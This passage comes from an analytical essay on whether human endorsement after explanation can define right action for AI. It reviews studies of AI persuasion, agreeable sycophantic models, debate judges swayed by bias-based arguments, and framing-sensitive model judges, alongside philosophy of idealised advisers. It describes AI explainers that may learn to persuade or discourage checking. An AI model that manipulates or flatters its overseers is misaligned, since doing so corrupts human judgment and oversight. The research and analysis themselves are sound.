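Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection on people. AI models held conversations with UK adults to try to change their opinions on political issues. In some conversations, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

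With two openly available models, selection moved opinions an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. For the smaller model, the total effect of a conversation rose from about 6 points to about 9. With models that large companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, the average gain was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may vary less, which would make selection less useful. This fits the example above, where choosing among ten versions gains nothing if they all succeed or fail together.

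Selection also changed the content of the replies, adding about one factual claim per conversation with the open models. Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive, but across the experiments, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring replies to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, so the models were still far from producing the version that would sway each person.

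Seeking approval is different from trying to persuade, since people can like an assistant without changing their minds. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one AI model. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

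About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it for feedback on their own emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Training on such ratings would push a model away from the most accurate version, but it might not make an ordinary model more flattering, because the agreeable versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. People were rating the assistant, though, not judging whether an action was right. The version they used made no measurable difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails.

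### Debates with a known culprit

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied verdicts that were definitely right or wrong. In debates about four short detective stories, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the facts but not invent new ones. Each of 369 people read one debate but not the story, then chose a suspect and earned a small bonus if they were right. In some debates both sides argued plainly, and in the others one side also used arguments aimed at a known bias, such as the tendency to trust longer answers or technical language.

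The bias-based arguments moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. But judges were right just over 51% of the time, barely above chance, whether or not a debate contained such arguments.

Overall accuracy stayed the same because the researchers gave the bias-based arguments to the right side about as often as to the wrong side, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Of the 297 judges who read debates with these arguments, 174 chose the side that used them and 153 chose the real culprit. If the arguments were split evenly between right and wrong sides, judges were correct roughly 60% of the time when the right side used them and roughly 43% when the wrong side did. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same even when many verdicts change.

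The plain debates make the result harder to interpret. In these, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 67% when the first speaker used bias-based arguments and 50% when the second speaker did. So the arguments seem to have helped only the second speaker. However, just 72 people read plain debates, and they read only one per story, so this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

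Liu and colleagues also report a strong order effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. Some stories were much harder than others, with accuracy among judges who explained their choice ranging from 29% to 72%. These differences in difficulty could account for the whole gap.

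Recognising bias-based arguments gave judges only limited protection against them. When asked afterwards, 30% of judges correctly named the side that had used them. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but they were no better at finding the culprit. They may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. In the plain debates, which had no such arguments, 49% of judges still reported noticing bias. Familiarity with a particular bias made no difference to how often people followed it.

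All four styles used the same evidence from each story, but one added a supporting reason and another relied on faulty logic. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. It also can't show which style mattered, because the estimated shifts ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points and none was statistically significant by itself.

The researchers also screened the debates in advance. They kept a debate with bias-based arguments only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using them and moved none away. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from arguments chosen partly because they worked on AI models, and it may overstate how much a typical wordy or technical argument matters. It is more relevant to a trained explainer, whose arguments would also have been selected. Still, these debaters were instructed to argue in a certain way, not trained to win. Both sides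 also never used bias-based arguments in the same debate, as two trained debaters probably would.

### Restating a claim

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) came closer to holding content fixed in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They had an AI model restate factual claims in five styles, such as citing an authority, appealing to general agreement or adding emotion. A second model checked whether each restatement made the same claim as the original, and they discarded the 8% that failed.

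People then judged whether claims were true, without looking anything up. They made 2,400 judgments, half of them about false claims. A claim's style affected how often they accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones (p = 0.23). These results are thin evidence that style can help false claims more than true ones, which would be worrying. If style had no effect, differences at least as large as the one for false claims would appear about 4% of the time. Finding one result above the usual threshold and one below it doesn't establish that the two effects differ, and De Lima and colleagues report no direct comparison.

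The researchers also conclude that the effect appeared mainly among people who knew the topic well. In the original wording, these people accepted 66% of false claims, compared with 52% among people who knew little about it. For each style, the researchers tested whether acceptance differed from 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Well-informed people exceeded that rate even with the original wording, so these tests mostly show overconfidence. Testing the effect of framing would require comparing each style with the original.

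Even here, the different versions of a claim had only roughly the same content. One claim was that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, and the emotional version also called him a legendary blues guitarist. That description isn't evidence of where he was born, but a reader may take it as a sign that the writer knows the subject. A cited authority, if it exists, is also a reason to believe a claim. The claims were single sentences without any supporting argument, so they are less like Christiano's detailed explanations than the detective debates are.

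### Adding an explanation

Other experiments keep a claim or recommendation fixed and add an explanation. People who see the explanation have more content than those who don't, so a change in their verdicts isn't a reversal. These experiments can still show whether AI-written explanations help people judge if a claim or recommendation is correct.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used 100 common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated how plausible an answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some saw an AI-written argument for the answer, some an argument against it, and some both. The researchers compared their 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings of the same answers without any argument. Averaged over the two sets of questions, the results were:

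| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument made people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. People did slightly better when they saw both sides than when they saw one, but still worse than when they saw no argument. This may apply only to common-sense questions, which people can usually judge well without help. People who know little about a question have more to gain from an explanation.

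Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary. If someone argues at length that an obvious answer is plausible, the listener may start to doubt that it is obvious. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of participants may have contributed.

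Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of the case and an AI prediction. Some also read an explanation that an AI model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

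The explanations did not measurably change how often people were right. People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but reliance seemed to level off or fall as the style became more persuasive. The extra reliance was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it would explain why people didn't get more answers right by following a fairly accurate AI more often.

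The case and the prediction stayed the same across the three styles, but the reasons in the explanations could vary, so this is only a loose test of presentation. It still shows that telling a model to be persuasive works much less well than selecting explanations that persuade people. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated language, which may have put people off. A system that learned from people's choices would probably have stopped using it.

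*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a fact-checking experiment. The 208 participants each considered eight claims. For each claim, they saw an AI system's verdict of true or false, how certain the system was, and two pieces of evidence they could click to open. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the system was or wasn't certain. Everyone then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The claims, verdicts and evidence were the same for all participants, so the researchers again added an explanation instead of rewording one.

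People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. Warren and colleagues attribute these results to the evidence, which people could check in seconds. Almost everyone opened at least some of it, whereas earlier studies found that few people follow links to outside sources.

But the explanations did reduce how much people checked. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. This could be harmless, since a good explanation summarises the evidence and leaves less need to read it. It could also be what Nguyen worries about, that people stop inquiring too soon because they feel they understand. The explanations in this experiment were not selected to win approval, and the researchers had edited them for consistency. The same drop in checking would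 be more dangerous if an explainer learned which summaries discouraged people from looking further.

### Whether a model could stand in for the judge

Collecting human verdicts is slow and expensive, so developers often have AI models grade other models' work. A model could replace the human judge in Christiano's definition only if it predicted what a person would endorse after hearing the explanation. Current evidence suggests that models predict this poorly.

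Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on discussions from an online forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They asked each model to answer as the person who wrote the post and judge whether each reply had changed that person's view. Guessing would have been right half the time. The best model was right about 59% of the time and the worst about 54%.

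People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material or used confident language, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so taking a majority vote among several models would not fix this mismatch. The test is hard, though, because it compares a model with a single person's reaction. Another human reader might not have predicted that reaction much better, and Chen and colleagues do not report how well a human reader would do.

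Palta and colleagues found another mismatch when they gave their common-sense questions to 17 models. On average, an argument for a correct answer raised the models' ratings but had lowered people's. An explainer trained on model judges' ratings would therefore learn to include arguments that make some human judges more doubtful.

Model judges are also affected by presentation. By 2024, researchers had found framing and anchoring effects in GPT-3.5, an early chat model. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, ran similar tests on Jev, a recent model that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each. On a version of the disease problem, Jev chose the certain program every time when the outcomes were described as gains and 97% of the time when they were described as losses. Among Tversky and Kahneman's students, 72% chose the certain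 program in the gain version and 22% in the loss version.

The probabilities were much less stable. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points on average. In a rewritten version of the problem, the same change lowered it by 11 points. This would hardly affect software that used only Jev's choices, but a system trained on its probabilities would get different rewards for the same content. Jev also recommended sentences 0.3 months longer after an irrelevant dice roll of 9 than after a roll of 3, compared with a gap of about 2.5 months for legal professionals.

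Famous problems may make a model look more stable than it is. On a well-known puzzle about whether someone is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also be an activist, Jev gave the right answer all 500 times. On a rewritten version with the same logic, it gave the wrong answer all 500 times. In another rewritten problem, reversing the order of the options reduced how often it chose the more effective safety program from 99.6% to 65.6%. A test of a model judge should therefore use new problems and vary the order of the options.

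The wording of the request matters too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two model judges choose between answers to ten questions, using two requests that meant the same thing. Each judge received each request 20 times per question, and its majority verdict changed with the wording in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these majorities may have been narrow enough to change by chance. *JudgeSense* (2026) allowed for this by comparing each judge's agreement across different wordings with its agreement when the same wording was repeated. Across 25 model judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. It fell by 0.181 on the worst task and 0.057 on the next, so a judge's stability depends heavily on the task.

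Explanations can also mislead models that act as judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that plausible explanations mainly make these judges more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

Researchers can show a model judge each version of an explanation as many times as needed, without the model remembering the others. This is a practical advantage over human judges, whose memory of one version can affect their response to the next, and it lets researchers count a model's reversals directly. But those counts may not apply to people, because models and people respond to different features of an explanation, and a version that never sways a model might still sway a person.

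## From shifting verdicts to the claim that there is no unique answer

People's verdicts sometimes change with the presentation, even when they have relevant training and time to think. This does not by itself show that such cases have no unique right answer. A stick looks bent in water and straight out of it, but that doesn't mean it has no shape. The conclusion is easier to defend as an objection to Christiano's definition, because that definition makes an action's goodness depend on what the judge would say.

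The argument against the definition goes like this:

1. An action is right if and only if the judge would endorse it after the best available explanation.
2. Sometimes the judge could hear either of two presentations of the same content, and no available explanation is better than either.
3. In some of these cases, the judge would endorse the action after one presentation and not after the other.
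4. So in those cases the definition gives no single answer about whether the action is right.

When two explanations tie for best, "the best available explanation" refers to neither, just as "the tallest pupil in the class" refers to neither of two pupils who share the greatest height. Reading the phrase as "any explanation that ties for best" is worse, because the same action is then both right and not right. A rule for ties would remove the contradiction, for example by counting an action as right only if the judge would endorse it after every tied explanation. But someone who reverses on the disease problem endorses each program under only one wording, so neither program would be right, even though they have to choose one.

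The conclusion covers only cases where the judge would reverse their verdict. It also depends on the definition, so someone who rejects the definition can accept the rest of the argument and still think that every action is either right or wrong.

### What makes an explanation the best

Two presentations of the same content are equally accurate, since any mistake in one is also in the other. They are also equally complete, because completeness depends on which facts, options and reasons an explanation includes. So if "best" means accurate and complete, every explanation ties with any rewording that keeps its content.

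Including both wordings in one explanation can help, but either the lives or the deaths still come first. A writer could balance the order by giving lives, deaths, deaths and then lives. The reverse pattern of deaths, lives, lives and then deaths is just as balanced, but it begins and ends with deaths.

How well people understand an explanation is a more useful standard, because understanding can vary while the content stays the same. If a patient's verdict changes when plain English replaces jargon, we can define the verdict that counts as the one given after the plain version. But some differences in presentation will leave understanding equal. People who read that 200 of 600 will be saved can answer the same questions about the outcome as people who read that 400 of 600 will die, as long as they can work out one number from the other.

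A defender could reply that exact ties are rare, and that a precise enough measurement would always put one wording ahead. Suppose 81% of readers answer a test question correctly after one version and 80% after the other. An experimenter would need roughly 12,000 readers per version to have an even chance of detecting that difference with the usual significance test. If the judge's verdict differed between the two versions, that one percentage point would decide whether the action was right. The definition would then give a unique answer, but it is hard to see why anyone should care about that answer.

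Persuasiveness can also break ties, but only once someone has decided what the explanation should persuade the judge of, because the most persuasive case for an operation is a different explanation from the most persuasive case against it. If "best" means most persuasive in favour of an action, any action a skilled writer could talk the judge into is right. Christiano's arrangement with two opposing experts avoids this by letting both sides compete, although someone still has to decide who speaks last.

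Combining the standards doesn't guarantee that one explanation will come out best. One may be slightly clearer and another slightly more thorough, and if nothing settles how to weigh clarity against thoroughness, neither is better than the other. That is enough for the argument, even if the two aren't exactly equal in quality.

Defining the best explanation as the one that leads the judge to the right verdict is circular, because the right verdict is already defined as the one the judge would reach after the best explanation. As a result, the definition gives no answer in the disputed cases, where the verdict depends on the presentation. Suppose Ana would accept an operation after reading about survival and refuse it after reading about deaths. If having the operation is right, the explanation about survival is the best one because it leads her to accept, and her acceptance after the best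 explanation makes the operation right. If having it is wrong, the explanation about deaths is the best one, and her refusal after reading it makes the operation wrong. Both suppositions are consistent with the definition, so it can't settle which is true. The definition does give an answer if Ana would accept under every presentation, but then it doesn't matter which explanation is best.

Researchers could avoid the circle by finding out which kind of explanation most often leads judges to correct verdicts on questions with known answers, then using that kind on questions whose answers are unknown. This plan is sensible, but it requires that some answers be right whether or not anyone endorses them.

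### Whether only close calls reverse

A defender of the definition might say that verdicts reverse only when the judge was already nearly balanced between two of them. Some evidence supports this. In the kidney experiments, people rarely departed from their usual answer except on controversial pairs of patients. When the order of the trolley cases affected ratings, it mostly changed the rating of Switch, which was close to the midpoint of the scale.

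The disease problem is a harder case. If people's leanings follow a bell curve and the wording moves everyone by the same amount, a fall from 72% to 22% choosing the certain program implies a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations. The 26-point average gap in later research implies a shift of about 0.7. Under these assumptions, the wording must be changing the minds of some people who had clearly leaned one way.

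The standard version can't show how unequal the two programs can be before the wording stops changing people's choices, because both save 200 people on average. Researchers could find out by varying the odds. Suppose someone who reads about lives saved takes the gamble only if it has at least a 45% chance of saving all 600 people, but would accept 20% after reading about deaths. Between those odds, their choice would depend on the wording. After reading about deaths, they would accept a gamble that saves 80 fewer people on average than the certain program, but after reading about lives saved, they would turn down one that saves nearly 70 more. It would be odd to call choices with differences that large close calls.

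"Close" could also mean either that a judge is undecided or that the reasons on each side are almost equal in weight. A judge can be undecided even when the reasons for one answer are much stronger. Someone could hesitate for an hour over whether a positive medical test means a 2% or a 90% chance of disease, when counting the cases settles it. A judge's indecision is therefore weak evidence that either answer would do, unless nothing beyond the judge's own view could settle the question.

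### Evidence of an answer, or what makes it correct

There are two ways to understand the link between endorsement and rightness. On the evidential reading, endorsement after an explanation is a sign that the answer is correct, but the answer's correctness doesn't depend on it, just as the temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer reading. On the constitutive reading, the endorsement makes the answer correct, as a vote makes someone president of a club.

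Reversals have quite different consequences on the two readings. Suppose researchers know that 100 actions are right and 100 are wrong, and show a judge both a favourable and an unfavourable presentation of each. This is one possible result:

| The judge endorses the action after | Right actions | Wrong actions | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both presentations | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Only the favourable one | 30 | 50 | 38% |
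| Neither | 20 | 40 | 33% |

On the evidential reading, the 80 reversals in the middle row show that the judge is unreliable, but each of those actions is still right or wrong. The reversals are even useful evidence, because in this example an action that the judge endorses only after the favourable presentation is probably wrong. On the constitutive reading, nobody could draw up this table, because nothing apart from the verdicts would decide which column an action belongs in. Those 80 actions would lack an answer unless the definition included a way to choose between the two presentations.

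Christiano's definition sounds constitutive, since it defines a good action as one that he would judge good. But the experiment he proposed is evidential, because it checks the judge's answer against an outside standard. The argument about reversals is therefore a stronger objection to the definition than to the experiment.

The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that the constitutive reading has a deeper problem. His argument, as set out in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), compares a person's responses to a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be correct, and charging it would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if a judge's endorsement makes an action right, it is unclear why the judge should first hear a good explanation. Requiring one seems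 to assume that there is already a truth for the judge to get right.

Sobel, who was writing about what is good for a person, thinks a better reason to want informed responses is that people should know what an option is really like before their attitude to it counts. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would include cleaning their palate between flavours, keeping them equally hungry and varying the order, in case toothpaste spoils whichever flavour comes first. These steps ensure that the person is responding to the ice cream, without assuming that there is a correct favourite apart from what they like.

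This is a good answer to Enoch, and it gives a reason to remove order effects, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. If someone always preferred whichever of peach and vanilla they tasted first, and nothing was wrong with either tasting, the test would have no result. Sobel's reason also doesn't help to choose between "200 saved" and "400 will die", since both describe the program correctly.

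Enoch was not convinced, and titled his response *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. *Normative Reasons* defends the constitutive side by comparing value with colour. Someone can think that being red is a matter of looking red to people and still say that a red car looks the wrong colour under a yellow street lamp. It is enough that appearances can misrepresent the colour, and the conditions for seeing it properly can be part of what "red" means. The comparison is helpful, but people largely agree that daylight is a good light for judging colours, and they have no comparable agreement about whether lives or deaths are the normal terms for describing a disease program.

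### Brandt and ideally vivid facts

Long before anyone applied it to AI, philosophers met this problem in theories that define a person's good by what they would want if they knew enough. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt defined "good" in terms of rational desire. A desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A man who wants to be a surgeon only because his father admired surgeons might lose the desire after dwelling on what surgeons do all day. If he would, becoming a surgeon is not good for him in Brandt's sense.

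Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence a person's desires in his test, so he excluded other people's authority and any appeal to what the person ought to want. This would make the test independent of anyone's values, provided that the effect of facts on desires did not depend on how someone presented them.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that they can't. People can represent the same facts in different ways, as with the photograph of the flooded school, and how they represent them affects what they want. Brandt's definition gives an answer only if one representation is the right one to use, and the facts don't determine which one that is.

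Asking for the most vivid representation doesn't settle the question. *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness* (Langkau, 2021) distinguishes vivid mental images from vivid imaginative experiences, and reports the philosopher Amy Kind's view that vividness is poorly understood and may resist analysis. A patient might picture a surgical scar in sharp detail without vividly imagining what living with it would be like. Even with a single clear notion of vividness, films of a successful operation and a failed one could be equally vivid.

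Brandt could reply that his procedure involves repetition, so the person could go through every representation until the differences disappeared. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would. Fifty minutes of thinking about the disease problem didn't remove the framing effect, but the people in that experiment had seen only one wording. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* also quotes his admission that people can't keep every feature of their options equally in mind at once, so they always fall short of ideal rationality. This gives an advantage to whatever is in front of them when they decide.

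Brandt also restricted the facts to those available in the person's own time. The philosopher Don Loeb objected that this makes someone's good depend implausibly on the science of their day. The word "available" creates a similar problem in Christiano's definition. In 1700, the best available explanation of bloodletting would have led many patients to endorse it. The constitutive reading implies that it was right to bleed them, while the evidential reading implies that they made an understandable mistake.

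### Comparing whole lives

Removing the limit on information leads to the full information account, on which a person's good is what they would want for themselves if they knew everything about their options, including what it would be like to live each possible life. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, published fifteen years before he replied to Enoch, Sobel concluded that this account was unworkable. That conclusion is compatible with his reply, since there can be a good reason to want fully informed judges even if nobody could be one.

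*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's argument, distinguishes two ways for an imaginary adviser to learn what different lives are like. One is to live them one after another and remember them all. But memories of earlier lives would change the later ones. Someone who has already been a banker in a large city can't learn what life in a remote village is like for a villager who has never left. The order would matter too, and ten lives can be lived in more than 3.6 million orders.

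The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next. Every life would then feel as it would to the person living it, but the adviser's judgments at different times might disagree. The villager and the banker might each pity the other. Ranking the lives would require a method for combining these judgments, and different methods could produce different rankings.

Gwern mainly responds that Sobel demands an adviser that never makes a mistake, which is too much to ask of any moral theory. An adviser that sometimes contradicts itself might still be good enough. This response works well on the evidential reading, where there is something for the adviser to be mistaken about. On the constitutive reading, the adviser can't make a mistake, because its preference is what makes one life better than another. If that preference changes depending on when someone asks, the account gives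 no ranking.

Connie Rosati, another critic, doubted that a single adviser could appreciate very different lives from a neutral standpoint. Norlin (1995) explains her argument by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing a life of sympathetic attention to others over a life of stubborn insensitivity means developing some feelings and suppressing others. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

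Rosati also argued that even if such an adviser existed, the real person might not care what it thought. The adviser would need empathy to understand how blunt criticism hurts the person's friends. A person without empathy may not care that the adviser wants to spare those friends. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be, and an informed adviser can appeal to those ideals. This would help someone who wishes they were kinder, but not someone who is content as they are.

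Norlin doesn't think Rosati proved that the adviser is impossible, and he points out that her objections apply to an adviser who knows everything. An account that required only everything the person is capable of knowing might avoid them. Christiano's definition is closer to this less demanding account, because the judge is a real person who has heard an explanation. But presentation is a bigger problem for the less demanding account, since a real person hears the explanation in one particular form.

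Even a perfect adviser might not avoid that trouble. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, considers Peter Railton's view that something is good for a person if their fully informed self would want them to want it. Shemmer argues that what the informed self could reasonably want for the person is limited by what it could reliably convey to them. It would therefore have to explain itself and choose its words like any other explainer. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* replies to five objections to these theories, including that nobody could reconstruct the preferences in question.

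### Insight or manipulation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how anyone could tell which way of improving a person's judgment is the right one. He imagines a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version recommends filling the world with intricate machines whose purpose he can't grasp, and insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien whose values have nothing to do with his. If the only standard is what an improved version of him would want, he needs some other way to decide whether this version is an improvement.

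His smaller examples are closer to ordinary explanations. In one, a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this could regard the book as brainwashing or as a compelling new view of life. After reading it, they would choose the second judgment. That doesn't show that the second judgment is correct, because their changed values make it look correct.

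One proposed test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator could have convinced the same audience of the opposite, the audience has reason to distrust him. A change of wording that can shift a verdict in either direction also fails this test. But Carlsmith points out that people come to love whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that manipulation. The novel, meanwhile, passes the test because it works only for egoism. The test is therefore more useful for identifying suspicious changes than for deciding whether a change was legitimate.

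Asking judges afterwards whether the explanation was fair does not help either. If a process can change what someone values, it can also change what they think of the process. Carlsmith concludes that a process can too easily produce a person who approves of it. People face the same circularity if they try to choose a voting system by voting under the best one.

People could rely on their present views about which explanations to trust, but these views may conflict with each other. A patient might want plain facts with no emotional appeals and also want to understand what an illness feels like. The patient's views might also be mistaken, and nothing can correct them if they are the standard for which explanation counts. A longer process of reflection could check them, but a still longer process could always check that one. Carlsmith compares this to a contest to name the largest number.

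### Where reflection starts

Reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous, asks people to adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until they all fit together. It seems to offer a way out, since a verdict that changes with the wording would not survive the adjusting. But the result may depend on where people begin. Consider three claims, adapted from one of Carlsmith's examples:

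- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy an expensive suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no moral difference between the two cases.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose someone considers them one at a time and accepts each unless it conflicts with what they have already accepted. They will always reject whichever comes last. Any of the three can come last, so the same person could reach three different conclusions, each of them coherent. One is that people must donate large amounts to charity, another is that they may let a child drown to save a suit, and the third is that distance, or something else, is morally important.

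A more careful person would give up the claim they were least sure of. If they were 90% confident in the first claim, 80% in the second and 70% in the third, they would drop the third, whatever order the claims came in. Order could then affect the result only by changing how confident they felt. The trolley experiments suggest that order can do this, since people judged Switch more harshly after seeing Push. But the participants were giving first reactions and were not asked to bring their views into equilibrium.

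A separate worry is that people with different convictions may reach different equilibria. Christiano's definition allows for this, because it defines goodness relative to a particular judge. It would be a bigger problem for the definition if one judge, given the same convictions and arguments, could reach any of several equilibria.

Rules for how to reflect might reduce the number of possible endpoints, but someone has to choose the rules. One suggestion is to reason about values in whatever way works in subjects like physics and mathematics. Scientists, for example, prefer simple theories partly because simple theories have a good record of being true. On the evidential reading, using those methods for values is at least a reasonable bet. On the constitutive reading, as Carlsmith notes, there is no truth for simplicity to indicate, so a person who prefers a messy set of values to a simple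 one is not making a mistake.

### Accepting that some questions have no answer

Perhaps the definition doesn't need to answer every question. No precise number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are clearly bald. A commenter on Gwern's summary argues that a theory of well-being can leave some lives unranked in the same way. On this view, if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some would recommend another, neither life is better for that person. Carlsmith adds that even if his possible idealised selves disagree about a lot, none of the plausible ones would devote his life to eating bricks. Where they all agree, he can defer to them without deciding which is the real authority.

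This answers the claim that reversals make the definition useless, but its appeal depends on how many questions have no answer. A word like "bald" is useful because most heads are not borderline. If at least a quarter of people would change their choice on a problem as simple as the disease problem, there may be many borderline cases among the complicated decisions for which people most need explanations. The people affected may also find it hard to accept that there is no answer to whether an operation was right.

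The claim that there is no unique answer also leaves open what to do. A doctor who accepts that there is no fact about which of two treatments is right for a patient still has to give one of them. Williams notes in *Decision making under indeterminacy* that philosophers hardly agree on what attitude to take towards a claim they know to be indeterminate. He models his own answer on the use of a range of probabilities to represent uncertainty.

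### Treating a reversal as a tie

If a judge's choice between two options depends on the wording, one could say that the options are equally good and either choice is fine. We can test this by slightly improving one option, which should make it the winner if the two were exactly tied. Suppose a patient's choice between two treatments changes with the wording, and the first treatment is then offered with a slightly shorter hospital stay. If the treatments had been tied for the patient, they should now choose the first under both wordings.

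A patient who still reverses may have values that don't rank the treatments at all. Philosophers call this incommensurability, which Andersson and Herlitz describe as the impossibility of determining whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to another. But the wording might also influence the patient more than a shorter hospital stay does. The test can rule out an exact tie, but it can't show whether the patient's values are incomplete or the presentation is biasing the patient's choice.

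Treating reversals as ties also gives explainers too much power. Suppose a judge firmly opposes an action under nine presentations but endorses it under a tenth, which someone designed to get round the objections. If one reversal counts as a tie, the tenth presentation makes the action acceptable. Treating reversals as ties seems reasonable for a choice between holidays, where little apart from the person's own preference could settle it, but it is much riskier for actions that could harm other people.

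### Choosing which process has authority

Carlsmith responds that people should stop looking for a process that already has authority over them. He sees an idealised self as only a possible adviser, and a person can decide how far to trust it. When a friend was upset that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and the parts of himself that would lead to it. On this view, some choices help to create a person's values, so there is no earlier fact about those values for those choices to get wrong.

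For endorsement after explanation, this could mean that the person judging decides in advance which explanations to trust. A patient might ask for both survival and death rates, with the risks first, and agree to be guided by the verdict they then reach. Someone who chooses the format before learning about a particular operation can't pick the one that gives the answer they want. But the way someone describes the formats may still affect that choice.

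Choosing a process also has a downside for people who already have firm convictions. One argument for always deferring to long reflection is that people gain a better answer if different kinds of reflection agree, and lose nothing if they don't. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that someone who cares deeply about a goal does have something to lose, because a fairly arbitrary process might lead them to abandon it. That seems right, although a fanatic could use the same objection as an excuse not to listen.

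The larger difficulty is that judges often give verdicts on actions that affect other people. A patient can reasonably choose which explanation to rely on when deciding whether to have an operation. But if a hospital manager decides to close a ward after hearing the explanation they trust most, that does not make the closure right for the patients, who may have good reasons to want a different explanation, order of presentation, or judge.

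## Ways to define endorsement so that presentation matters less

A defender of Christiano's definition could respond to reversals by adding a condition that a verdict must meet to count as an endorsement. Economists have studied such conditions in detail because they usually treat people's choices as the best guide to what is good for them, and framing effects make those choices conflict.

### Requiring the same verdict under every presentation

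The strictest condition is to count only stable endorsements. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, put a similar idea into mathematics. They write a person's choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame, meaning any observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order of names on a ballot is one example. Option x then ranks above option y if the person would choose x over y under every frame:

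x ≻ y if c({x, y}, f) = x for every f.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a slightly stricter test. x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the frame or the other options.

Suppose a patient ranks three options differently under two wordings:

| Wording | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rates | surgery | radiation | no treatment |
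| Death rates | radiation | surgery | no treatment |

Surgery and radiation both beat no treatment under either wording, so both rank above it. Neither treatment beats the other under both wordings, so the test doesn't rank them against each other. The doctor learns that the patient should have some treatment, but not which one.

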